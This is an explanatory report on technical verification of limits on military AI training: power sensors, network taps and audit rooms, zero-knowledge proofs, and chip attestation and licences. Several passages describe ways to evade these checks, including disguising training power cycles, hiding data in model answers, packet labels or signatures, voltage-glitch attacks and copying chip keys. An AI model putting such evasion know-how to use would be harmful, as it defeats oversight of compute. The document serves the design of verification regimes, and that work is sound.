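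The researchers set the program to raise a false alarm in 1 percent of five-minute periods. It then detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs when the meter took at least two readings a second and averaged each over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, it detected 33 percent.

Most of the disguises tested made little difference to detection. The most effective one hid training in 73 percent of five-minute periods. The program still detected 87 percent of runs disguised this way by combining its results over a day, with false alarms on about 0.1 percent of days. In small-scale training, this disguise also required 93 percent more computation to reach the same result, which would lengthen a 2.9-day run at the reference site to 5.6 days.

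These results depend on the accuracy of the simulation, including a model of inference that the researchers devised themselves. In a real data hall, power controllers and large batches of inference could produce a power cycle similar to that of training. The program would also detect permitted training, and it cannot distinguish a run that will stop at 10^21 FLOP from one that will continue to 10^24.

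### Why energy does not reveal the amount of training

Inspectors can make only a rough estimate of the amount of training from the total energy used, because the energy per operation varies. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, tested this on the A100, an older NVIDIA chip. One operation used between 0.8 and 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mainly on the number format and also on the numbers involved. Even if inspectors knew that the declared work used a 16-bit format, each operation could use between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules, so the number of operations performed with a given amount of energy could vary by a factor of about two.

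The energy total cannot rule out hidden work that fits within this uncertainty. To find the most operations that could be hidden, the researchers divided the uncertain energy by the lowest cost they measured for a hidden operation, 0.51 picojoules. In the worst case, the declared work takes up 42 percent of the chip's capacity:

(0.42 × (2.19 − 1.10) + 0.13) ÷ 0.51 ≈ 1.16

The 0.13 allows for uncertainty about the power the chip uses for everything except computing. The result means that an operator could be hiding up to 1.16 times the work the chip could do at full speed in the declared format. This figure can exceed 1 because the chip computes faster in some formats than in others. A real operator might not be able to hide that much, but in a test the researchers hid 0.41 times the full-speed amount without raising total energy above what honest work could have used.

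They did not extend the calculation to a whole facility. If 0.41 applied across the reference site, the hidden work could reach 10^24 operations in 2.8 days, about as fast as open training in the hall.

Inspectors could narrow the uncertainty by rerunning the declared work on their own chips and measuring its energy. That would lower the limit from 1.16 to 0.34, and further assumptions about the hidden work and the chip's other power use would lower it to 0.059. But inspectors would need to know the chip's clock speed to reach these figures, and Kimpson and colleagues say that no method ready for use can provide it. Even at 0.059, the site could secretly reach the MIRI draft's ceiling for post-training in two days. Energy totals are therefore too imprecise to enforce that draft's limits, and the timing of changes in power is more useful.

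### False alarms at the reference site

One false alarm in 8.8 hours is tolerable for a single chip. If every chip at the reference site had its own monitor and the false alarms were independent, there would be

10,000 × 24 ÷ 8.8 ≈ 27,000 a day

If an inspector spent ten minutes on each, the site would need about 570 inspectors working eight-hour shifts.

The true number could be very different, because Kimpson's one false alarm came while the chip was idle. The test day included less than half an hour of declared inference without hidden training. The monitor raised no alarms in that time, but the test was too short to rule out a rate as high as 6.3 false alarms an hour. At that rate, a busy hall would have 1.5 million false alarms a day.

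Inspectors could remove most of this burden by combining the alarms from different chips. They could count the alarms in each ten-second block and investigate only when there are 20 or more. At 27,000 false alarms a day, the hall would average about three per block and would reach 20 by chance about once in 1,600 years. A training run on 1,000 chips would probably set off hundreds of alarms within seconds. A group of 19 chips could stay below the threshold, but it would need five months to reach the ceiling for post-training. Inspectors could also look for chips that stay in alarm for hours, since a normal chip would average only about three brief false alarms a day.

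This calculation fails if the false alarms are not independent. A software update or a new model could change the current in thousands of chips on the same morning.

Most isolated alarms are also too short to matter. If each of the 27,000 lasted ten seconds and the chips were really training at full speed the whole time, they would perform 2.7 × 10^20 FLOP a day, less than 3 percent of the MIRI draft's reporting threshold. Over a year this would add up to almost 10^23 FLOP, so inspectors should keep a running total.

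A facility meter would be much easier to manage. If it gave false alarms in 1 percent of five-minute periods, there would be about three false alarms a day for the whole hall. Inspectors could use it to decide when to examine the chip sensors more closely.

Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which starts an investigation but does not prove a breach. Inspectors could ask the state what the chip was doing and have the state repeat that work, to see whether the current followed the same pattern. If the pattern differed, they would need a trustworthy record of the original computation.

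### What the sensor could reveal

Rahman and Tajdari describe their readings as privacy-preserving because they contain no weights, training data or program code. That is reasonable for readings taken once a second, but faster measurements can reveal more. Gargiulo and Kulp cite experiments in which attackers used side channels to recover the structure and weights of models and to reconstruct users' text. Rahman and Tajdari cite an experiment in which the magnetic field around a chip's power cables, which is the field the inspectors' clamp measures, revealed the structure of a neural network.

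Even a slow meter would show when the hall was unusually busy, which could warn a rival of an operation. The 2026 experiments did not measure how much an observer could learn this way.

The state would also reveal some of its military plans by declaring its work. Kimpson's method needs a recording of every kind of permitted work, so if the state asked to add one, the inspectors would learn that its armed forces were about to use a new model or use an old one differently.

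### Releasing only an alarm

An information barrier, like those designed for warheads, could process the readings in a sealed box and release only an alarm. The box could discard much of the sensitive information at the start. The facility program subtracts the average power, which would show how busy the hall is, before it looks for a cycle. It also needs at most a few readings a second, which is probably too slow for most attacks on the model itself.

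That program is fairly simple, too. Finding the best path takes fewer than 20,000 comparisons every five minutes, so it could probably run on something like the 1975 processor that researchers used in their prototype for warheads. A system that monitored every chip would be much harder to make trustworthy. Kimpson's monitor uses 500 decision trees, and both sides would have to check the 10,000 sensors the site would need.

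The alarms themselves could reveal secrets. A list of alarms with times and chip numbers would show when the hall began unusual work and how many chips it used. One yes-or-no answer for the whole hall every six hours would reveal much less, and inspectors would still have a chance to catch a forbidden run before it reached the ceiling for post-training. Reaching that ceiling takes about seven hours.

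If the box erased its readings after each answer, however, neither side could show whether an alarm was real or false. They might instead store the readings under a joint seal and examine only the minutes around an alarm. None of the 2026 experiments tested a detector behind an information barrier, so a state that accepted power sensors today would have to trust the inspectors with the raw readings.

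## Sealed records and audits inside the site

An alarm from a power sensor shows that a chip departed from its declared work, but not what it did instead. To find that out, inspectors need a record that the state cannot change later. The state, however, needs to keep the record's contents secret. A cryptographic hash can meet both needs.

A hash function turns data of any length into a short string. The widely used SHA-256 produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Changing one letter of a file changes the whole string, and nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from the string or to find another file that matches it. A state that gives inspectors the hash of a log in March keeps the log but commits to its contents. If it produces the log in June, inspectors can check that the hash is the same.

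A hash hides a message only if outsiders cannot guess the message. If an officer's reply could only be "approve" or "reject", an inspector could hash both words and see which one matched. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one specialised chip could guess almost any meaningful sequence of fewer than seven tokens within a month. It recommends hashing at least ten tokens together. Military messages in a standard format are easier to guess, so they would need longer groups.

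A commitment prevents later changes to a log but doesn't show that the log was accurate in the first place. The hash therefore has to come from equipment that the inspectors trust and that observes the real work.

### One request through the MIRI design

Cankaya's working draft from MIRI, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, describes how this could work between rival states. Cankaya assumes that each side has the best hackers in the world and would cheat if it expected to get away with it.

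When an analyst at the reference site asks a model to summarise a week of ship movements, the request travels along a network cable to a pod, a group of perhaps 200 chips that work together. The answer returns the same way. A network tap on the cable copies all traffic, including file transfers and other people's requests, without distinguishing between them. The tap is a simple circuit with no software, so hackers have little to attack. It computes a hash for each group of packets, the small units in which networks send data.

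The tap sends only these hashes to the two sides, which store them and record when they arrived. The tap adds no timestamps, because a dishonest device could hide a message in their last digits. The state keeps the traffic and recomputes the hashes from its own copy to check that the tap has sent nothing else. The state also writes a manifest listing which piece of work each run of hashes belongs to.

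Weeks later, the inspectors pick some of the stored hashes at random, and the analyst's request is among them. The state must bring the matching traffic into an isolated audit room at the site. The room holds at least three computer systems, including one that the state trusts, one that the inspectors trust and one that a third party supplies. Each has its own air gap, and all receive the same data.

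Each system checks that the traffic matches the stored hashes and the manifest. It then runs the declared model on the analyst's request again and compares the result with the recorded answer. Finally, it checks whether the treaty allowed the work, which is easy if that depends on whether the model was on an approved list and much harder if it depends on the work's purpose. If the systems agree, the room releases their verdict. When they find nothing wrong, the verdict can just repeat the hashes that the inspectors picked, so the inspectors learn nothing about the ships.

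The state fails the audit if it cannot produce the traffic or if the traffic does not match the hashes. A re-execution that gives a different answer is more ambiguous, because the cause could be a false declaration or a technical fault. If the systems disagree, no verdict leaves the room. A different answer or a disagreement between systems would lead to an investigation, but Cankaya leaves the rules for that investigation to the negotiators.

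Re-execution needs fast AI chips, which are too complex for either side to inspect fully. Each side therefore supervises these untrusted chips with a small computer that it trusts. The small computer gives the chips the analyst's request but withholds the recorded answer, so a sabotaged chip cannot copy the answer and has to compute it.

### Controlling what leaves the room

In Cankaya's design, each side has to trust its own small computers but not the other side's. The only parts both sides have to trust are a few optical ones, which contain no electronics that could process data. An optical splitter, for example, is made of fused glass fibres. Light enters through one fibre and leaves through two, which gives both sides the same signal. An engineer can check the splitter with a microscope.

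The inspectors send requests into the audit room over a one-way link, which has a laser at the sending end and only a light detector at the receiving end. Splitters on the link let the state watch for any signal coming back out of the room.

The outgoing signal is harder to control, because the inspectors' device could hide a message in the timing or colour of its light. The state's equipment therefore converts the signal to electricity and sends it again from its own laser, with its own timing, which removes everything except the agreed bits. Another splitter returns a copy of the new signal to the inspectors' device, which compares it with the original to check that the state has not changed the bits.

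A rigged device could still leak information through deliberate faults. Suppose the inspectors' system gives a wrong verdict whenever the data mention a certain port. The systems' verdicts would then differ, so no verdict would leave the room, and the inspectors would learn that the port was in the data. Each deliberate fault can leak one bit. Cankaya proposes that the two sides agree on a maximum number of faults and investigate if there are more.

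The state should also insist on erasing the systems' memory after each audit. A system that remembered secret information from one audit could leak more of it by choosing which later audit to spoil. Spoiling one chosen audit out of 1,024 would reveal 10 bits.

### A gateway for the whole hall

Cankaya and colleagues put their equipment at the point where a whole data center connects to the outside world. Their gateway is meant to stop the state from getting the results of secret computation out, but it does not prevent the computation itself.

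Hashing packet contents is not enough for this, because the sender can also hide messages in the packets' labels, such as the port number, which the sender can often choose freely. A sender who chose between two port numbers on each of 1,000 connections a second could smuggle out about 10 megabytes a day. The gateway overwrites such numbers with random ones that the two sides generate jointly, much as they would when drawing servers to inspect. It also releases packets on a fixed schedule, because the gaps between packets could carry a message.

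The model's own answers are a much larger hiding place. Re-execution may not reproduce an answer exactly, so inspectors would have to accept small differences, and the state could hide data in them. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this could carry about 0.1 bits per token. If each chip at the reference site produced 2,000 tokens a second, the hidden data would amount to

10,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 2 million bits per second

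At that rate, a model with 70 billion weights, or 140 gigabytes, would take six and a half days to transfer out. This is a worst case, in which the hall runs at full capacity and the state controls every answer. Exact re-execution would prevent this.

A gateway offers less protection at a military site, where someone could carry the weights out on a memory card or use a forbidden model at a terminal inside the hall. Taps around each pod give inspectors more detail, but a pod of 200 chips could still train a model without sending anything past its tap. It would reach the draft treaty's 10^23 FLOP ceiling for post-training in about two weeks.

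Inspectors would therefore have to account for the chips' time. If the declared answers needed six hours of work but ten hours had passed, the state would have to explain the other four. Power sensors could help show whether the chips had been idle. Cankaya includes this accounting in the design, but the research on it is still unpublished.

### A neutral data center

Harack and colleagues propose holding the audit away from the site, in a neutral data center that the two sides build, secure and monitor together, ideally in a third country. The state's own data center produces the commitments, and the state later sends the matching data in encrypted form to the neutral center, where computers check it and then delete it. Nothing enters or leaves the neutral center without the consent of both sides, and each might keep the right to wipe the machines if someone attacked the building.

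This would avoid building an audit room at every site. States could also move some of their ordinary AI work to the center, which would give them more reason to stay in the agreement, because they might lose the chips used for that work if they left.

But a military would have to send its target lists and intercepted messages abroad, to machines that its rival had helped to install. Harack and colleagues are themselves unsure whether it is realistic to expect armed forces to do this. They also say the main technical barriers to such a center are security problems with no publicly known robust solution.

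If the software could not settle a case, a human assessor might examine the data in the center and report only yes or no. Because the assessor would remember the secrets, they might then have to live in isolation for years. Harack and colleagues think this would be unworkable in most cases.

In Cankaya's design, confidential data never leaves the site, even encrypted. This makes the audit room the better choice for a secret hall, although the inspectors would have to keep their own computers in a state-controlled building. The room could be as small as three server racks, so the state could shield and guard it far more heavily than the whole hall. Each room adds a place where a leak could occur, so the approach suits a few very sensitive sites better than a large commercial network.

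### How many records to check

Inspectors can sample recorded time intervals in the same way they sample servers. If forbidden training fills 10 percent of the intervals, 29 random checks have a 95 percent chance of finding some of it. If it fills 0.1 percent, inspectors need about 2,995 checks for the same chance. The number of checks needed depends on the share of intervals that contain forbidden training, not on the size of the hall.

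At the reference site, the draft treaty's limits correspond to small shares of a year's work:

| Hidden training | Share of the hall's yearly capacity | Checks needed for a 95 percent chance of finding it |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 0.79 percent | 377 |
| 10^23 FLOP | 0.079 percent | 3,778 |

The state would gain little by using fewer chips for longer. If each record covers one pod for ten seconds, a slow run on one pod fills about as many records as a fast run on every pod. Checking weekly instead of yearly would take about the same total number of checks, roughly 71 a week for the lower limit, but inspectors would find a breach much sooner.

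Repeating this much work takes little of the hall's compute. Re-executing ten seconds of work by a 200-chip pod 3,778 times takes about 2,100 chip-hours on each audit system, if that system runs as fast as the original. The hall has 88 million chip-hours available each year.

The figures depend on a check always exposing any training done in the interval. They also depend on the state being able to produce every record, which is harder at a secret site.

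### Secret networks and secret programmes

Many classified networks have no outside connection, but the hashes still have to reach the inspectors. A permanent cable to a rival government would alarm security officers, even if it carried data only one way. The tap could instead combine each day's hashes into a single hash and show its 64 characters on a screen. The state could check the characters before an inspector copied them by hand. Inspectors could still ask for any part of that day's traffic later and detect tampering, because changing any of it would change the combined hash.

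A daily hash would also keep the hall's schedule secret. A tap that sends a hash after a set number of packets reveals how busy the hall is. Making a hash every ten seconds, even when there is no traffic, avoids this.

Intelligence agencies divide their most secret work into compartments, and a person cleared for one is not allowed to see the others. A random sample could bring material from two compartments into the same audit room. The state could give each compartment its own pods, taps and audit room, but the inspectors would then learn how many compartments there were and roughly how large each one was. Neither tap design deals with this problem.

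Erasing the room's memory between audits would be simpler. One method fills the memory with random data and then tests whether all the data is there, which leaves no space for anything else. Cankaya estimates that this would take tens of minutes for a pod's working memory and hours for its drives. At about ten checks a day, there would be enough time to do this between checks if the room's systems had no drives.

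### Missing records

The state has to keep its traffic for as long as the inspectors may ask for it. Under Cankaya and colleagues' worst-case assumptions, the reference site would produce up to 126 petabytes (126 million gigabytes) a year, which would fit on hard drives costing about €2.3 million. The security risk matters more than the price, because an archive of everything analysts had asked in a year would be a very valuable target for spies. The state would therefore want to delete it early.

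A treaty could allow only a very small share of records to be missing. If it allowed 1 percent, the state could train at full speed for 3.65 days a year and delete the records of that training. That is enough time for 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, more than the draft treaty's ceiling for any training run. Allowing 0.05 percent would limit the hidden training to about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, below the ceiling for post-training.

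### Results that do not repeat

Computers round off as they add, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. In a language model, this occasionally changes a word of the answer. The order depends on the type of chip, the software, how the chips divide up the model, and how many requests they process together.

Cankaya would have the state log these details along with the exact weights. Only the number of requests processed together changes from moment to moment, so the log would be short. Cankaya has written a program that uses such details to imitate the original chips' rounding for a model with 4 billion weights, but has not optimised it for speed. Cankaya and colleagues also cite software from the Chinese company DeepSeek that makes a large model's results repeatable, supposedly with little loss of performance.

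Agents are harder to audit, even though a tap can record what their tools return. Harack and colleagues warn that their scheme is not enough on its own for AI that uses outside tools such as the internet, because the model could pass data in and out through those tools. A military agent that queries live sensors and databases would raise the same problem.

### The inspectors' hardware on a secret network

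The inspectors' tap would have access to the site's traffic in readable form, which may be the hardest part for a defence ministry to accept. Keeping the tap's circuit simple would give the state some reassurance that it had not been tampered with, but not proof. Cankaya points to researchers who sabotaged a chip by changing the chemical treatment of its silicon, which left the layout unchanged and was nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. The state would therefore have to rely on controlling everything that left the tap, including radio signals and signals sent along the power cables.

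Cankaya thinks engineers are much more likely to succeed in keeping such hidden channels below about 1,000 bits per second than in eliminating them. At that speed, smuggling out the 140-gigabyte model would take 35 years. But that is also about 20 words of text a second, enough to send out a war plan or give orders to a forbidden agent. A limit that protects against the theft of weights would therefore not protect the state's other secrets or enforce a ban on agents. Cankaya warns that even a few bits could matter in the audit room, where the inspectors' computers work directly on secret data.

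Both designs also need equipment that rewrites packets as they pass. Unlike a tap that only receives a copy, this equipment could cut the hall off from its commanders if it broke down or the inspectors sabotaged it.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof could remove the need for inspectors' computers in the audit room. The state would prove mathematically that a committed model had produced a recorded answer, without showing the inspectors the model, the question or the answer. Checking a proof usually takes seconds or less, but producing one is slow.

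A system called zkLLM took 803 seconds on one A100 chip to prove that a 13-billion-weight model had processed 2,048 tokens. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, tested zkLLM's public version on one layer of a smaller model. The proof took 249 times as long as the ordinary computation, and proving all 32 layers would have taken about 25 minutes. Proofs of training require even more computation. With another system, proving one step of a light form of post-training took about four minutes for a 7-billion-weight model, 11,100 times as long as the step itself. The same step for a 13-billion-weight model did not fit in the memory of a 40-gigabyte chip.

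Whether the computing overhead of zero-knowledge proofs is acceptable depends on how much the state has to prove. Harack and colleagues judged in 2025 that the proofs were impractical at scale. Cankaya, who treats them as a backup plan, argues that they are already useful for some checks when combined with random sampling. At zkLLM's reported speed, one A100 GPU could produce 3,778 proofs in 35 days. The company Attestable claims a much higher speed, 53 tokens a second for a model with 31 billion weights, but Xia and colleagues note that the figure comes from a blog post that was not peer reviewed.

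Proofs would leave gaps even if they took no extra computing power to produce. A proof that a declared answer is correct does not show that the chips did nothing else, so the state would still need taps and a full account of the chips' time. Most of these proof systems also reveal the structure of the model, which a military might want to hide. The proofs use whole numbers, while AI chips normally calculate with rounded fractions, so the two results can differ slightly. Researchers have not yet found a practical way to reproduce the chips' exact rounding inside a proof.

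Xia and colleagues suggest making commitments during the work and producing proofs only for samples chosen later. They cite a post-training system that already makes such commitments, which slowed training by 11 to 36 percent, but that system checks the samples by re-running them on trusted hardware instead of using proofs.

### What engineers have built

Many of the parts exist, but no one is known to have assembled them into a working system.

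| Part | Progress so far |
|---|---|
| Optical splitters and one-way links | Commercial products |
| Taps that record network traffic | In routine use, for example at the Frankfurt stock exchange |
| Circuits that hash fast network traffic | Research designs |
| Equipment that removes hidden messages from packets | A prototype on a reprogrammed network switch |
| Complete gateway | A paper design and a software simulation |
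| Exact re-execution | A slow program for a small model, and repeatable software for larger ones |
| Erasing memory in a way inspectors can check | First experiments |
| Audit room with cross-checked computers | A paper design |
| Neutral data center | A proposal |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Research programs for models with up to 13 billion weights |

The gateway simulation handled 39 million bits per second, while the reference site could send out up to 32 billion. Cankaya and colleagues point out that Google's software for routing internet traffic can already process 37 billion bits per second on a single server. They estimate that a demonstration device would cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. They designed the gateway for companies that serve outside customers, so even a successful demonstration would not show whether it could handle the problems of a secret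 military network.

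## Checks built into AI chips

Cankaya's audit room checks the work of AI chips from outside, on the assumption that nobody can trust the chips. Other researchers would rather have the chips produce the evidence. A chip could issue a signed report, called an attestation, giving its identity, its rough location, the software it is running, how much computation it has done and which other chips it is connected to. It could also enforce a limit, for instance by slowing down when a licence expires.

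### One attestation, step by step

An attestation depends on two linked numbers, a private key and a public key. The chip signs messages with the private key, which should never leave the chip. Anyone with the public key can check a signature, but producing one requires the private key.

Suppose inspectors want to know what software a chip at the reference site is running. At the factory, the maker fuses a private key into the chip and signs a certificate linking the matching public key to the chip's serial number. Whenever the chip starts, it checks the maker's signature on its firmware, the low-level code that controls it, and refuses to load the firmware if the signature is wrong. It also hashes the software it loads.

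The inspectors then send the chip a random number. The chip signs this number together with the hash and returns the signed report. The inspectors check the signature against the maker's certificate to confirm that the report came from that chip. The random number shows that the report is new, because an old report would contain a different number. Finally, the inspectors look up the hash in a list of approved software.

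This identifies the software but not what the chip did with it, which matters because general AI software can both train and run models. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a more detailed scheme from the company EQTY Lab. The hardware keys sign a record of the starting software, and a temporary key signs all the code and data that the chip loads afterwards. An auditor with the complete logs could check what the chip had done. A military would not hand over such logs, so the auditor would have to check them in an audit room at the site.

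### What commercial chips can do in late 2026

The H100 already has a fused key, signed firmware and attestation, according to Ansari. NVIDIA designed these features for cloud computing, where customers share machines that somebody else owns. They do not protect the chip against an owner who attacks the hardware. Citing work from 2025, Ansari wrote in April 2026 that the features did not yet cover a job spread over several chips, though NVIDIA had suggested that its next generation would.

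Location checks have developed fastest, because the United States wants to stop smuggling. On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA said it would require some overseas cloud companies to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that verifies which chips they have and where, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. The tool already covers more than 100,000 chips. It is probably the software described in TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. Customers install that software themselves, and it estimates a chip's location from the delay in the chip's messages to NVIDIA's servers.

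Congress may make such checks compulsory for exports. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that by early December congressional leaders had agreed to put the Chip Security Act into the annual defence bill, but neither had become law. The March version of the act, quoted by Rehman (2026) in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, would give the government a year to require a way of telling whether an exported chip had gone to a forbidden country. Periodic on-site audits would meet that requirement.

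The American chip industry's association called the tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, said NVIDIA's representatives had told him privately that tracking was feasible, though they put nothing in writing, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Even if tracking is feasible, the bill would do little to help verify a treaty on military AI, because it covers chips sent abroad, not those on American bases, and concerns where a chip is rather than what it computes.

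Ansari sorts 20 mechanisms into four levels of readiness. Near-term mechanisms need engineering work but no basic research. Mechanisms that need research are plausible but have no working prototype. Nobody has a clear way to build the speculative ones.

| Function | Commercial chips in late 2026 | Ansari's rating in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and approved software | Fused keys and signed reports | Near-term on commercial hardware; needs research to withstand a state |
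| Location | Software that some customers run | Near-term in software; needs research for tamper-resistant hardware |
| Amount of computation | Counters meant for debugging | Needs research |
| Permitted cluster size | No treaty-style limit in the chip | Speculative in the chip; near-term with outside equipment |
| Expiring licence | Intel has sold a similar way to unlock processor features | Needs research; politically speculative if others can disable the chip |

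### A separate guarantee processor

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding a second processor to each AI chip or small group of chips. All data and instructions going to or from the AI chip would pass through this guarantee processor. It would be much simpler than the AI chip, and its design would be public, so engineers from both sides could study it without learning the AI chip's trade secrets.

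A tamper-resistant enclosure would surround both processors and the chip's memory. If sensors detected an intrusion, a separate circuit would erase the private key, so the chip could no longer sign reports. The circuit could also blow fuses that permanently disable the chip. Petrie and Aarne think an enclosure that merely shows signs of tampering is enough for checking past work. Disabling the chip matters when a state has promised not to do something in future, because the state could otherwise break open the enclosure and keep using the chip.

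To count computation, each guarantee processor would attach a signed receipt to every intermediate result. In a 2.9-day training run at the reference site, each chip performs 10^20 FLOP, so the receipts would add up to

10,000 × 10^20 = 10^24 FLOP

The processors could combine the receipts and report to inspectors only whether the total exceeded the limit. They could also account for all the hall's working and idle time and certify that none of it went into a forbidden run. Inspectors would learn far less this way than from the hall's logs.

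A state could try to cheat by moving a half-trained model out of the system and bringing it back disguised as ordinary data, which would hide the earlier computation. It could also train several small models separately and use them as parts of a larger one. Petrie and colleagues guess that outside work like this would rarely help a state more than a tenfold increase in computation would, and they suggest setting limits lower to allow for it. That could mean lowering the MIRI draft's main ceiling to 10^23 FLOP, the same as its ceiling for post-training.

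Guarantee processors could also limit cluster size by encrypting traffic so that a chip can exchange data quickly only with an approved group. At the reference site, this could limit each group to 128 chips without inspectors tracing the cables. But the hall replaces about ten chips a week, and each new chip would need approval to join its group. If a foreign official had to give that approval, the official could delay repairs.

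### Location checks without an outside connection

A location check uses the speed of light. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number and times the signed reply, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can be no further away than

300,000 km per second × 0.010 seconds ÷ 2 = 1,500 km

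A slow network makes the chip look farther away but not closer. Ansari cites an estimate that a worldwide system would need several dozen landmarks and cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

The inspectors already know where the reference site is, so they would use the check to confirm that nobody had moved its chips to a secret hall. If the site has no outside connection, they could install a landmark inside it. Timing the replies would not help over such short distances, because each millisecond the chip spent signing would add 150 kilometres to its possible distance. But if the inspectors had confirmed that no cable or radio link left the reference hall, any valid reply would show that the chip was still there.

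The check fails if the state has extracted the chip's private key, which Scher and Thiergart consider the main security problem. Staff could copy the key to another device, leave that device in the hall to reply to the landmark, and move the chip elsewhere. Inspectors would still have to open some servers and count the chips.

### Licences that a rival could withhold

An owner can block an order to shut down by unplugging a cable. Petrie and colleagues therefore propose that the chip stop, or do only limited work, unless it regularly receives a new signed licence. This could work at an isolated military site, because a licence is a small file that staff can carry in.

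In one design that Ansari describes, a chip without a valid licence falls to 1 percent of its normal performance. At that speed, the reference site would need 29 days to reach the MIRI draft's ceiling for post-training and 289 days to reach the main ceiling. The site would also have almost no capacity for intelligence analysis or support to commanders.

A defence ministry is unlikely to let a rival control its chips' licences, since the rival could refuse to renew them just before an attack. A rule that chips must install updates creates the same danger. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a guarantee processor might block its chip unless it installs an approved update at set intervals, such as every three months. Whoever approves the updates could then shut down the chips by refusing to approve one.

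They offer several ways to limit this power. A decision might need approval from a majority of states, so that no single rival could stop the chips. Chips without a licence might still run approved models, so that only training would stop. That would suit a ban on training, but an approved model might later prove dangerous, and nobody could reliably withdraw the permission. A state could also bind its own chips to a rule for a fixed period. No foreign government could then switch them off, but the state could not lift the limit if a war began.

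A chip that only reports would let inspectors detect a breach without giving them the power to shut down the data hall. Ansari points out that the IAEA works with the consent of its members and cannot remotely disable a nuclear plant. A military might accept reporting on those terms, but it seems unlikely to accept a licence that depends on a foreign signature.

### An owner with unlimited physical access

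The inspected state owns the chips and can keep them for years, whereas most computer security assumes that an attacker has limited time with the hardware. Cankaya warns that the state would test an attack in secret on copies before using it on the real system.

One common attack changes a chip's firmware and then briefly disturbs the chip's voltage as it checks the firmware's signature. This can make the check pass when it should fail, and the chip then runs firmware that reports whatever the state wants. Designers can make the attack harder by having the chip repeat the check.

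A good enclosure would help, but engineers have little experience building one for hot, powerful chips. In 2025 Petrie and Aarne knew of only four devices on sale with the highest rating under an American standard for protecting cryptographic equipment. Nobody had publicly broken any of the four, although researchers had broken an older IBM model. It was unclear how well the four would resist an attack by a state.

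Ansari's case for tamper-evident equipment also applies to chips. A state laboratory can open a chip and edit its circuits, but doing this to thousands of chips would be too expensive, and inspectors might find the damage. These obstacles limit how much training a state could hide. Even so, 100 compromised chips could reach the MIRI draft's ceiling for post-training in about a month, and a cheap voltage attack that worked on every chip would remove the limit.

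### Who made the chip

A state that buys foreign chips may worry about hidden functions. China's cybersecurity regulator asked NVIDIA whether location features could give the United States access to secure systems, according to TRT World. NVIDIA denied that they could.

Inspectors have more reason to worry if the state makes its own chips, because its factory could keep copies of the private keys and use them to sign false reports. The factory could also alter the silicon so that the counter did not record certain work. Ansari considers this kind of tampering more serious than attacks on individual chips, because one change to the design affects the whole production run.

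Inspectors would therefore need access to the factory. Petrie and colleagues propose registering powerful chips, supervising the plants that make the guarantee processors, and taking samples apart to compare them with the published design. If 1 percent of the processors were altered, inspectors would have to destroy about 300 to have a 95 percent chance of finding an altered one, even if they recognized every altered processor they examined. A state with its own factories could also leave the system by making chips without guarantee processors.

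Petrie and Aarne suggest using three guarantee processors from different manufacturers and accepting the answer that at least two of them give, so that a single rigged processor could not produce a false report. They also suggest programmable chips with a regular layout, which are easier to check for unexpected circuits. But more suppliers would mean more chances for sabotage, and a military may not want a rival's processor attached to every chip in the hall.

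### Can rivals trust the same processor?

Petrie and colleagues say they are confident that engineers can build some version of their design, but they accept that early versions may be less secure. They think the original idea, in which chips enforce the rules without anyone knowing where the chips are or who owns them, is probably out of reach for now. Early versions would need occasional inspections and a register of chips.

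Cankaya thinks researchers should give much lower priority to processors that two rivals must both trust. It is hard to prove that a chip has no hidden flaw, because skilled attackers can hide one almost anywhere. Even a sound processor depends on other complex parts, such as the electronics that turn light from a fibre into bits. Making such parts trustworthy to one country's own security agencies takes years and expensive factories. Cankaya adds that three decades of work on jointly trusted equipment for measuring warheads succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

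The disagreement is partly about how much security is enough. A few false reports would not ruin the inspectors' work, because a few chips take a long time to train a large model. But one rigged chip that leaked a list of targets could do the inspected state serious harm. Attestations could themselves carry such a leak, because some signature methods use random numbers in which a chip can hide data. If a maker kept copies of the keys and each chip hid 32 bytes in one report a day, the reference site could leak

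10,000 × 32 = 320,000 bytes a day

or roughly 50,000 words. At a secret site, this favours Cankaya's approach. The reports could go no further than an audit room inside the hall, which would release only a yes or no. Cankaya accepts hardware keys and seals as extra protection but would not rely on them alone.

### Chip checks compared with added equipment

Network taps and power sensors are the main alternatives that inspectors could add to an existing hall. Petrie and Aarne also consider adding guarantee processors to existing chips, most simply by replacing the network card that connects a server to the rest of the cluster. The card would not detect eight chips training together inside one server, but those chips would need about a year to reach the post-training ceiling. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one such retrofit in under two years, but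 no finished version is publicly known.

| | Features in today's chips | New chips with guarantee processors | Taps and sensors added outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to deploy | Available now for commercial use | 3.7 to 7.9 years from the start of work by chipmakers | Cankaya's goal is weeks or months, but nobody has built a complete system |
| Existing chips | Some recent models | None | Most, whoever made them |
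| Secrecy | Short reports, but full checks need detailed logs | Only an agreed answer leaves the enclosure | Taps handle readable traffic, so the state must control their output |
| Resistance to tampering | Weak against an owner with a laboratory | Potentially strong, but unproven against states | Depends on guards, cameras and comparing results |

Petrie and Aarne's estimate of 3.7 to 7.9 years includes one to four years to add the hardware to new chip designs. The rest is the time until older chips are no longer useful for training the most advanced models. If chipmakers started in December 2026, the process would finish between 2030 and 2034.

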